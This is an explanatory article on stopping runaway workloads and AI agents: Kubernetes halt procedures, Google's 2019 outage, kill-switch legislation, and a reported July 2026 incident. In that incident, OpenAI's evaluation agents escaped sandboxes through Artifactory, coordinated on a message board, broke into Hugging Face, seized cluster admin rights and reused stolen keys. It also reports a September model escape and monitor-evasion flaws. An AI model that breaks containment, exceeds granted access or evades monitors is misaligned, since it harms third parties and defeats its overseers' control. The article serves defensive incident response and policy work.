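Suppose the engineer's web server runs ten replicas on five nodes, two on each. Flux applies the server's Deployment file from Git every ten minutes. The file omits the replica count because the same repository contains a Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, which sets a minimum of four replicas. Cluster Autoscaler adds and removes nodes.

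In the recommended order, the responder saves copies of the objects, suspends Flux, deletes the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, sets a quota of zero pods in the namespace, and then deletes the Deployment. Half a minute later, the ten pods are gone. She then looks for leftovers, such as a pod that a colleague relabelled for debugging. After about ten minutes, Cluster Autoscaler automatically begins to remove the empty nodes.

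Then she deletes the files from Git and resumes Flux. She removes the quota last. If she has missed a writer, the quota blocks its attempts to create pods, and the failures leave an error message.

Now suppose she takes the same six steps in reverse:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the five machines | Ten new pods wait for room, Cluster Autoscaler orders machines, and the pods run again within minutes |
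| Delete the remaining pods | Ten new pods start within seconds |
| Delete the Deployment | All pods end, but at its next pass Flux creates the Deployment again with one replica, and the autoscaler raises the number to ten |
| Set a quota of zero pods | The ten running pods stay |
| Delete the autoscaler | The Deployment stays at ten |
| Suspend Flux | Flux makes no more changes, and ten web servers are running |

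She has carried out every step, but the workload is as large as it was at the start. The result depends partly on timing. If she sets the quota before Flux's next pass, no pods are running at the end, but Flux still recreates the Deployment, and its pods start when someone lifts the quota.

### Google's outage of 2 June 2019

During a major outage, Google had to stop its own automation before it could rebuild what the automation had taken down (Google Cloud, 2019).

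The software that controls the routes in Google's network ran as ordinary jobs under the company's cluster management software. Before maintenance in a data centre, an automated system stopped the jobs there or moved them elsewhere. Three faults combined. Staff had configured the network control jobs to stop during maintenance, and had marked the clusters that ran them as eligible for a rare type of maintenance. A bug also allowed the automation to stop several clusters at once, even in different places.

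| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:45 | Maintenance begins at one site, and the automation stops network control jobs at several |
| 11:47 to 11:49 | Users begin to notice problems |
| 13:01 | Engineers have found the cause and halt the automation |
| 14:03 | Rebuilt configuration begins to roll out |
| 15:19 | Network capacity begins to return |
| 16:10 | Full service resumes |

The network was built to run for a while without its control plane, and it did so for several minutes. Then routes between some sites disappeared, and the affected regions lost more than half of their usable capacity, according to Treynor Sloss (2019), *An update on Sunday’s service disruption*. Treynor Sloss, the Google vice president responsible for keeping services running, wrote the day after the outage that engineers had quickly identified the cause of the congestion. According to the later account, the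 automation was not halted until 76 minutes after the maintenance started. The two accounts may refer to different things, since it is easier to find out why the network is congested than why its control jobs have vanished.

The engineers restarted the control jobs only after they had halted the automation. It's plausible that an earlier repair would not have held, because an active maintenance event could have stopped the restarted jobs again, but this is an inference, since Google Cloud doesn't report an earlier attempt that failed. This automation was removing jobs, whereas a responder usually faces automation that restores them, but in both cases the responder has to stop the automation before changing what it writes.

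Google also kept the automation off after service returned, until it could add safeguards. A responder has the same reason to leave a deployment tool suspended until she corrects the files it reads.

Recovery took three hours after the halt, partly because stopping every copy of the control jobs at several sites had destroyed their configuration data, which engineers had to rebuild and redistribute. Google planned to store the configuration at each site and expected this to make recovery about ten times as fast.

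### Selective halt or total shutdown

All six steps take time and some knowledge of the workload. Cutting off power or network access to everything takes less knowledge, which makes it attractive when a dangerous program is running and nobody is sure what started it.

| | Selective halt | Power off everything | Cut the network to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes if staff know the writers, hours if they don't | Immediate on each machine, but slow to arrange across many sites | Often seconds, through a few firewalls or switches |
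| Programs still running | None, if staff found every path | None on the machines that lost power | All of them, without outside contact |
| Chance of return | Low, unless staff missed a writer | High when the power returns, because the desired state is intact | High when the connection returns |
| Collateral damage | Other workloads in the same namespace, at most | Every workload, and all evidence in memory | Every service that needs the network, including the responders' tools |

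A network cut stops a program from attacking other systems or copying data out, which may be the most urgent aim. But the program keeps computing, and the controllers in an isolated cluster keep replacing whatever dies. If the cut separates a member cluster from an active federation hub, the hub can respond by starting more copies.

The 2019 outage gives some idea of the collateral damage, though it reduced the network's capacity without cutting it off entirely. Virtual machines in four regions were unreachable for the duration. Google's debugging tools failed because they competed for the same congested network, and engineers had to travel to secure facilities built for such an emergency. Some effects outlasted the outage. Half of all configuration updates for the Cloud Endpoints service failed for almost two days.

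A rough calculation can help with the choice. Let t be the time a selective halt takes, p the chance that staff miss a writer, and d the extra time the workload then runs before they stop it again. A total shutdown takes time s. On average, it saves this much running time:

```
time saved = t + p × d − s
```

Suppose a selective halt takes 15 minutes, with a 20% chance of a mistake that adds another hour, and a total shutdown takes five minutes. The shutdown saves 15 + 12 − 5 = 22 minutes on average. It is worth doing if 22 more minutes of the workload would cause more harm than losing all other services until staff can restart them. A faulty web server clearly would not justify a total shutdown, but an AI agent that is breaking into other companies' systems could. The formula assumes that the shutdown reaches every machine, which gets less likely as the number of sites grows.

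There are also steps in between. A network policy, a Kubernetes rule about which connections pods may make, can cut off a single workload in seconds without affecting the rest of the cluster. It works only if the cluster's network software enforces such rules, and connections that are already open may survive. Operators can also power off just one cluster or one group of accelerator machines.

Total shutdown makes most sense when responders have lost control of the API server, or when an intruder has administrator rights and can undo each step the responders take. Even then it only postpones the selective halt, because every Deployment is still in the store. Staff should bring back the control plane first and keep the other machines off. They can then delete the workload while no kubelet is available to start it, and check the machines' disks for static pod files before restoring power to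 the nodes.

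## What did it take to stop OpenAI's agents in July 2026?

OpenAI took ten days to stop the agents. Its staff began stopping their runs on 19 July 2026. Over the following days, they blocked new runs, removed accounts that agents had created, ended the training and use of the model that had driven most of the trouble, and started to rebuild a whole Kubernetes cluster. On 29 July, they shut down one more version of that model.

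The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit security flaws. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But agents found ways out through Artifactory, a service that supplied the sandboxes with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

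Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their findings don't cover the shutdown. Almost everything known about the shutdown comes from OpenAI's own technical report, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

### The decision of 27 June and the restart of 7 July

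OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also mentions this decision.

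A week later, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it down. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a new copy and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt Artifactory, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

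The repair changed a service that the workload used, but not the workload itself, so ExploitGym could still be run with the same 898 tasks. These included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them had the same reason as before to look for a way out.

OpenAI does not describe any controller that recreated agents after responders had killed them. In July the evaluations came back because people restarted them. A team inside the company had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

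### From the first alert to the last checkpoint

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At first, they hadn't known that the alert was connected to ExploitGym or Hugging Face.

| Date in July | What OpenAI did | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
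| 19 | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | Killing instances |
| 19 to 20 | Disabled ExploitGym, then blocked it from running at all and took it out of the evaluation index | Changing what runs next |
| 20 | Terminated six pods that agents had created | Killing instances |
| 20 | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Removing credentials |
| From about 20 | Reinstalled compromised nodes and started to rebuild the cluster | Rebuilding |
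| By 23 | Shut down the model family's known workloads and locked away its weights | Killing instances, changing what runs next |
| 25 | Stopped training and inference for the main model and its derivatives | Killing instances, changing what runs next |
| 29 | Shut down another checkpoint from the same family | Killing instances, changing what runs next |

The 1,200 agents worked elsewhere and had created these six pods in the cluster for their own purposes, so ending the evaluation runs would probably have left the pods in place. OpenAI's timeline also records that pods and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, but it doesn't identify who deleted them. Agents may have been cleaning up after themselves, so when a pod is gone, a responder can't assume that a colleague removed it.

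The block on ExploitGym stopped any new launch of the evaluation, whether a person or a program attempted it. In Kubernetes, an admission policy that refuses new pods has much the same effect. OpenAI started disabling launches at about the time it began stopping runs, but did not block them completely until 20 July. A new launch in that interval could have started more agents, though OpenAI doesn't mention any such launch.

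Blocking one evaluation did not stop the model from running in other tests or in training, so OpenAI had to find every workload that used it. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all workloads of the model family were off. But it did not stop training and inference (running a model to get output) for the main model and its derivatives until 25 July, and it found the other checkpoint after that. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that on 23 July two members of Congress introduced a bill on AI shutdowns that named the incident.

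OpenAI doesn't explain how these dates fit together. The people who reported the shutdown on the 23rd may have left out the derivatives, models built from the original. The last checkpoint may have taken longest to find because it had little traffic. OpenAI doesn't link that checkpoint to any attack, but its late discovery shows that the company had no complete list of where the model was running.

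OpenAI also moved the model family's saved checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added to its public disclosure that it had deactivated the main model and cut off researchers' access to it. Staff could no longer restart the model without permission, even for a harmless experiment.

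Deleting accounts was not enough to remove the agents' credentials, because on 13 July agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators again. Anyone who holds such a key can issue new credentials after every deletion, so responders have to replace the key too. OpenAI also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that carried the message board, cut the sandboxes' outbound network access, and later removed Artifactory from the sandbox environment.

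### When an intruder controls the cluster

On 19 July, agents gained full administrator rights in an OpenAI Kubernetes cluster that supported the virtual machines used for sandboxes. This is the hardest case for a responder, because an ordinary halt depends on the cluster's stored state being trustworthy and on nobody undoing the responder's changes.

An administrator can alter any object in the store. She may delete a suspicious Deployment while an identical one keeps running under a harmless-looking name. If she sets a quota of zero pods, the intruder can remove the quota. She checks her work by listing objects through the API server, but the intruder may have changed what her account is allowed to see. An intruder who also controls a node can leave a static pod file there, or a program that runs outside Kubernetes and does not appear in its records.

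She could compare the store with the company's files in Git, which would reveal some additions. But controllers and operators create many legitimate objects that aren't in Git, and an intruder's object can look like one of them. The comparison also doesn't cover anything on the nodes' disks. So after removing everything she finds, she still wouldn't know whether she had missed something.

A rebuild avoids that search. Staff create a new cluster from definitions stored elsewhere, reinstall the nodes from clean images and issue new keys. They shouldn't restore etcd from a backup made after the break-in, because that would also restore the intruder's objects. OpenAI started a full rebuild of the cluster, its managed Kubernetes environment, the database and the storage.

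A rebuild takes time, and the old cluster has to stay stopped meanwhile. The responder needs a way to stop it that doesn't go through its control plane:

- She can have the cloud provider terminate the machines. This needs an account whose credentials the intruder has never been able to read, and in July the agents had also reached credentials for OpenAI's cloud services.
- She can cut the cluster off at a firewall that it has no power to reconfigure. Programs inside keep running.
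- If the intruder is an AI agent, she can stop the model behind it. An agent can't choose its next action without the model's output, wherever its sandbox is running.

Stopping the model doesn't stop ordinary programs that an agent has already started. On Hugging Face's servers, agents had installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds. Such a script is much less dangerous without a model to write those commands, but somebody still has to remove it.

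### What Hugging Face could stop

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but couldn't halt them, because they were running at OpenAI. The last recorded agent action on Hugging Face's systems was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The ExploitGym runs continued for six more days, and agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks.

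Until 20 July, the people who knew about the attack, including Hugging Face, didn't know which company to ask to stop the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

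Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists steps much like OpenAI's. The company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their foothold, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and revoked and replaced credentials. It also tightened the admission controls on its clusters. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

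Hugging Face rebuilt many more machines than it knew were compromised. It replaced roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The agents had scattered code from security tests across the servers, and staff could not tell it apart from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* adds that the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about. Some of these were probably clean, but proving it could have taken longer than replacing them.

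Responders had to work out what the agents had touched before they could decide what to rebuild. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the task because the log was full of real attack commands, so staff switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and ran it on their own machines. They now advise other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

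### New rules, and a failure in September

OpenAI's technical report also describes planned tooling to find and halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. With such a tool, responders on 19 July could have stopped every ExploitGym run, or every agent using one model, without first working out which run had caused the alert.

Monitors check the models' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI was also working on infrastructure to terminate an evaluation automatically if nobody responds, and on clearer rules about who may stop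 a run and who may approve restarting it.

Under the 30-minute rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June the run continued because they saw no need to stop it. If both half-hour limits had applied to the alert of 19 July, the runs would have paused by about 13:03 UTC, nearly three hours before agents took over the first node in the cluster.

OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring for this behaviour during the investigation, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch something new.

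On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in DNS filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

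Monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic stop failed. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff who expect dangerous runs to stop automatically may assume that a run still going is safe. If the alert counted as severe, the human backstop didn't work as intended either, because the 30-minute rule should have caught the failure.

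OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls it the second pause in three months. The first followed the July incident, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources to safety.

The restart after the September pause differed from the one on 7 July because OpenAI changed the workload as well as the systems around it. It decided not to resume training the model that had got out, and planned a fresh run with more alignment work. Other training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with fixes to the monitoring and shutdown systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape from their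 sandboxes, and closed the several ways out that they found.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes an outside pilot review, by METR and Redwood earlier in the year, that also found weaknesses. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, which would also have disabled any shutdown that waits for a monitor's alert. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

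### A switch at the model

OpenAI has since deployed a central system for stopping research workloads. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to stop a job and the end of its model output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains the mechanism:

1. A researcher registers a job and gets an identifier for it. A job that runs agents also needs an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough.
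2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the program that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the engines cache earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to bring it down to zero.

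Control Room doesn't kill the job's processes, which may keep running without model output. If an orchestrator restarted them, the inference engine would refuse every copy that used the same identifier. This falls short of a halt, because the instances and anything they have started are still there. But it doesn't depend on the job or on the cluster where the agents' sandboxes run, so it could still stop agents who had become administrators of that cluster. It would be less reliable if they controlled the machines that run the inference engine. A colleague who registered the same job again would presumably get a new identifier, which responders would have to stop separately.

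If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the engines reject all requests until it is working again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. By contrast, a Kubernetes node that loses its control plane keeps its containers running. OpenAI's choice means a fault in Control Room can interrupt harmless research across the company. The stricter mode covered frontier research at launch, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

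OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside Control Room, which might have found the 29 July checkpoint sooner. As CIOL notes, the company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system, so the 35-second figure is still OpenAI's own claim.

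## How can anyone show that a halt is complete, and what would the law require?

A responder who lists the pods and finds none has shown only that no instance is running in the places she searched. To show that the workload has halted, she also has to give every program that could restore it a chance to act, and check that nothing comes back. The main US bill on the subject, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to confirm a shutdown but does not specify what they must check.

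### What a count of zero can miss

An empty list is compatible with a workload that will be running again within the hour, or one that never stopped:

- A controller may be between passes. Flux can be 50 minutes from its next one.
- A cluster may be disconnected. Its own controllers keep its copies alive, while staff at the federation hub see none.
- A scheduled job may not be due yet. A pipeline that deploys every night does nothing at noon.
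- The list may be incomplete. It can leave out a Deployment under another name, a force-deleted pod on an unreachable node, or a whole cluster that nobody remembered.

### How long to watch

The responder should keep watching for longer than the slowest controller takes to act. Where one program feeds another, their delays add up. Where several paths could each restore the workload, the slowest path sets the period:

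```
observation period > max over all paths (sum of the delays along the path)
```

Suppose she has halted a large model server by deleting its files from Git, resuming Flux and leaving a quota of zero pods in place. The observation period starts when she resumes Flux, because watching while the writers are paused shows only that the pause is holding. With the quota in place, any writer she missed will cause an error instead of starting the model. In this example, the operator and the built-in controllers need a minute in total.

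| Path | Delays | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Queue autoscaler | 30 seconds to the next check, then 1 minute | 1.5 minutes |
| Flux | 60 minutes to the next pass, then 1 minute | 61 minutes |
| Nightly pipeline | 24 hours to the next run, 20 minutes to run, then 1 minute | 24 hours 21 minutes |

She therefore watches for at least 24 hours and 21 minutes. Then she lifts the quota and watches for another 27 minutes, which allows 17 for a ReplicaSet controller that is waiting to retry and 10 for the model to load. The whole check takes about 25 hours. Any pass can fail, for instance because Flux can't reach the repository, so two full cycles are safer than one.

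A monthly job would stretch the period to a month. It's quicker to run the job by hand while the quota is still in place and see whether it tries to create anything. Some causes follow no schedule, such as a colleague restoring a backup. A timer can also run longer than anyone would think to wait. UniSuper's private cloud was deleted when a forgotten one-year term expired.

A shorter watch still has some value. Say staff put the chance that they missed a writer at 20%, and think a missed one is equally likely to act hourly or daily. A quiet hour rules out the hourly kind, but a daily writer would have stayed quiet 23 times out of 24:

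```
chance of a missed writer = (0.1 × 23/24) / (0.8 + 0.1 × 23/24) ≈ 11%
```

So an hour of silence roughly halves the doubt, and most of what is left concerns the daily writers.

### Evidence that does not depend on the workload's name

A search by name finds only workloads whose names staff already know. Searching all clusters for pods by image digest also finds renamed copies, because the digest is a hash of the image's contents and stays the same when someone copies the image under a new name. It misses images rebuilt with even a small change.

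For AI workloads, staff also need to search by model. They can look for pods that mount the storage holding the weights, large downloads from that storage, and inference requests that name the model. Derivatives have different weights and therefore different hashes, so finding them requires a record of which models came from which. Even the developer can miss a derivative, as OpenAI did with the checkpoint it found on 29 July.

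Audit logs can show that nothing has created a pod or workload object since the halt. The search should include refused requests, because a refusal under the quota shows that something is still trying to create one. It should also cover every namespace, since the quota covers only one. If an intruder may have had administrator rights, log copies are good evidence only if they left the cluster before the break-in or go straight to a store the intruder can't alter.

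Readings from outside the cluster, such as power draw, don't rely on Kubernetes records. An accelerator uses much more power when busy than when idle. Suppose a hall holds 1,000 accelerators that each draw 100 watts idle and 700 watts busy. After a complete halt, they should draw 100 kilowatts together. If the meter shows 130 kilowatts, the extra 30 correspond to 50 busy accelerators, since each adds 0.6 kilowatts. A meter that can be wrong by six kilowatts could miss ten busy accelerators.

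The power reading has to come from the power supply, because an intruder could falsify figures that software on the node reports. It can't identify the workload, so it works best in a hall where nothing else should be running. It can miss a model server that has loaded its weights but has no requests, which may draw little more power than an idle machine, and an agent's harness, which needs no accelerator. Network readings can catch some of these workloads. A switch or firewall records connections regardless of what the node reports, and a script that checks in with an outside server every few seconds produces a regular pattern.

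| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A full observation period | Writers that act on a cycle | Writers that wait for an event or a person |
| Search by image digest or model | Copies under other names | Rebuilt images, unrecorded derivatives |
| Audit log | Attempts to create instances, and who made them | Clusters where logging is off, programs outside Kubernetes |
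| Power readings | Busy accelerators that no list mentions | Idle model servers, small programs |
| Network readings | Contact with other systems | Programs that compute without communicating |

Each of these checks can fail for a different reason, so agreement between them is worth more than repeating any one of them.

Staff can test the checks beforehand by rehearsing a halt. They start a harmless workload with the same deployment tool, autoscaler and federation hub as the real one, and have colleagues halt it. A second team can hide an extra copy under another name. The rehearsal shows how long the halt takes and whether the searches find the hidden copy. It also tests the automatic parts, such as a shutdown mechanism like the one that failed at OpenAI in September 2026.

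### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office posted a draft of the text dated 13 July.

The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, to write rules within 90 days. These would require a covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

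1. Stop inference, so that the system produces no more output.
2. End all users' access to it.
3. Suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use.
4. Shut the system down.

A company is covered if it offers an AI system to others and it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. DHS would review these definitions every year.

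The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". That could be interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitor, or a loss of control. After determining that such an incident has happened and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, DHS may order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown.

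After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users, and confirm to DHS that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". DHS must then verify this "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Violations cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if they concern an emergency order.

At the $500 million threshold, a company earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the higher fine for each day of defiance would equal about two weeks' revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the daily fine would be about 15% of a day's revenue, which may not be enough to make it comply.

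These duties to confirm and verify are the bill's most useful part for anyone worried about workloads that return. But the U.S. House of Representatives bill doesn't define "shut down". A company could end every instance, leave the Deployment in the store and send its confirmation during the quiet minutes before a controller acts. Several things are left to the rules, or to the voluntary shutdown standards that CISA would have to publish within 180 days:

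- Whether the company must disable the controllers and deployment tools that could restart the system, and for how long it must watch them.
- What happens to stored state other than the weights and telemetry, such as queued tasks, files in Git and backups. The weights have to survive as evidence, but the bill doesn't restrict who may use them.
- How far the duty extends to copies elsewhere, including derivatives, copies at a cloud partner, and stolen or openly published weights.
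- Whether the company ever has to rehearse.

The bill also excuses a "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. If a system came back because staff had missed a pipeline, that could arguably count as a technical defect.

It is uncertain whether DHS could have used the bill in July. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, claims that the bill addresses that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists whether it does as an open question, and also notes that one of the models was unreleased while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", so DHS could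 argue that the exemption ended once the agents were on Hugging Face's servers. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could respond that the exemption still applied.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted it passed before the new Congress begins in January. If it hasn't passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) mentions a kill-switch duty among the proposals in Congress on 4 December, but reports no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation.

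### Other definitions of stopping

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, is narrower. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters for systems such as medical devices, where an abrupt stop could hurt a patient. The provision concerns one system in use, so an employer who stops the hiring software has met its purpose even if the model behind it keeps serving other customers.

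California's SB 1047 had a broader definition. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. The bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of the model, and the operation of all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. Developers would have had to be able to do this before training began. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the resources a customer was using. The bill didn't mention controllers or stored state either.

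The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress in November 2026. The firm also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Because it includes internal use, the FRONTIER Act would cover a case like OpenAI's evaluation more clearly than Lieu's bill does.

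Only a British proposal includes rehearsals. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), an amendment proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or of the AI systems in it. Data centres would need the equipment to comply, a secure channel for receiving the order, and regular emergency exercises. Before resuming, they would also have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence. This rule addresses the point at which halted workloads tend to come back. The House of Commons debated the amendment, along with many others, on 16 June 2026.

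| Measure | What has to stop | Check on the capability or the result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The system, its output or users' access | Company confirms, DHS verifies | In committee, November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | One high-risk system | Assessment of the design before sale | Law since 2024, with high-risk duties phased in later |
| SB 1047 | Training, the model and its derivatives | Yearly outside audit | Vetoed in 2024 |
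| UK amendment | A data centre or its AI systems | Regular emergency exercises | Debated June 2026 |

### The dispute over a required off switch

Supporters see a gap in the law. In the statement from Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI argues that nothing now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the ability to shut systems down to brakes, which let cars go faster, and expects developers who have it to win customers in riskier markets.

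An episode in June 2026 supports them on one point, that a company that has built and tested a selective stop can obey a narrow order without stopping more than the order covers. The Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

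Critics doubt that any switch would be fast enough, or work at all against a capable system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI runs across many machines and can't be shut off at a single point. Someone also has to notice the problem first. In Anthropic's tests of its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that models might one day learn to bypass a switch. A company can use its switch without waiting for a government order, which would be slow compared with an attack that takes hours. A switch at the inference engine also removes the need to find individual machines. Neither measure helps against a model running on hardware that the company doesn't control.

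A second objection is that a central stop command is itself a security weakness. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls the required switch a backdoor. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government access to private communications, and researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Lieu's bill gives DHS no key or remote access. The order goes to the company, whose own staff carry it out, and any company that runs its model on its own servers can already switch them off. The objection still applies to a badly protected switch, since an attacker or disloyal employee who reached it could shut down every service at once.

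The government could also misuse its power, and CyberScoop asks why foreign governments would rely on American agents that Washington can turn off. That worry had already come up in the British Parliament, where Chi Onwurah cited the Fable 5 restriction as evidence that a foreign state's decision could disrupt British public services (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). As safeguards, Lieu's bill requires the order to be proportionate and DHS to report to Congress, and it lets the company ask for reconsideration and go to court. However, asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. If a company took its full 48 hours to ask and DHS took the five days it has to answer, a mistaken order would shut the company down for a week.

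Halting a model also affects the services that depend on it. CyberScoop names banking, power grids and water systems, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the continuity of ordinary businesses. The bill directs DHS, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures such as slowing the system or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It doesn't require anyone to have a backup ready. A hospital or bank that has never practised working without the model won't know how well it copes until an emergency, so rehearsals would have to include the customers as well as the company that controls the switch.
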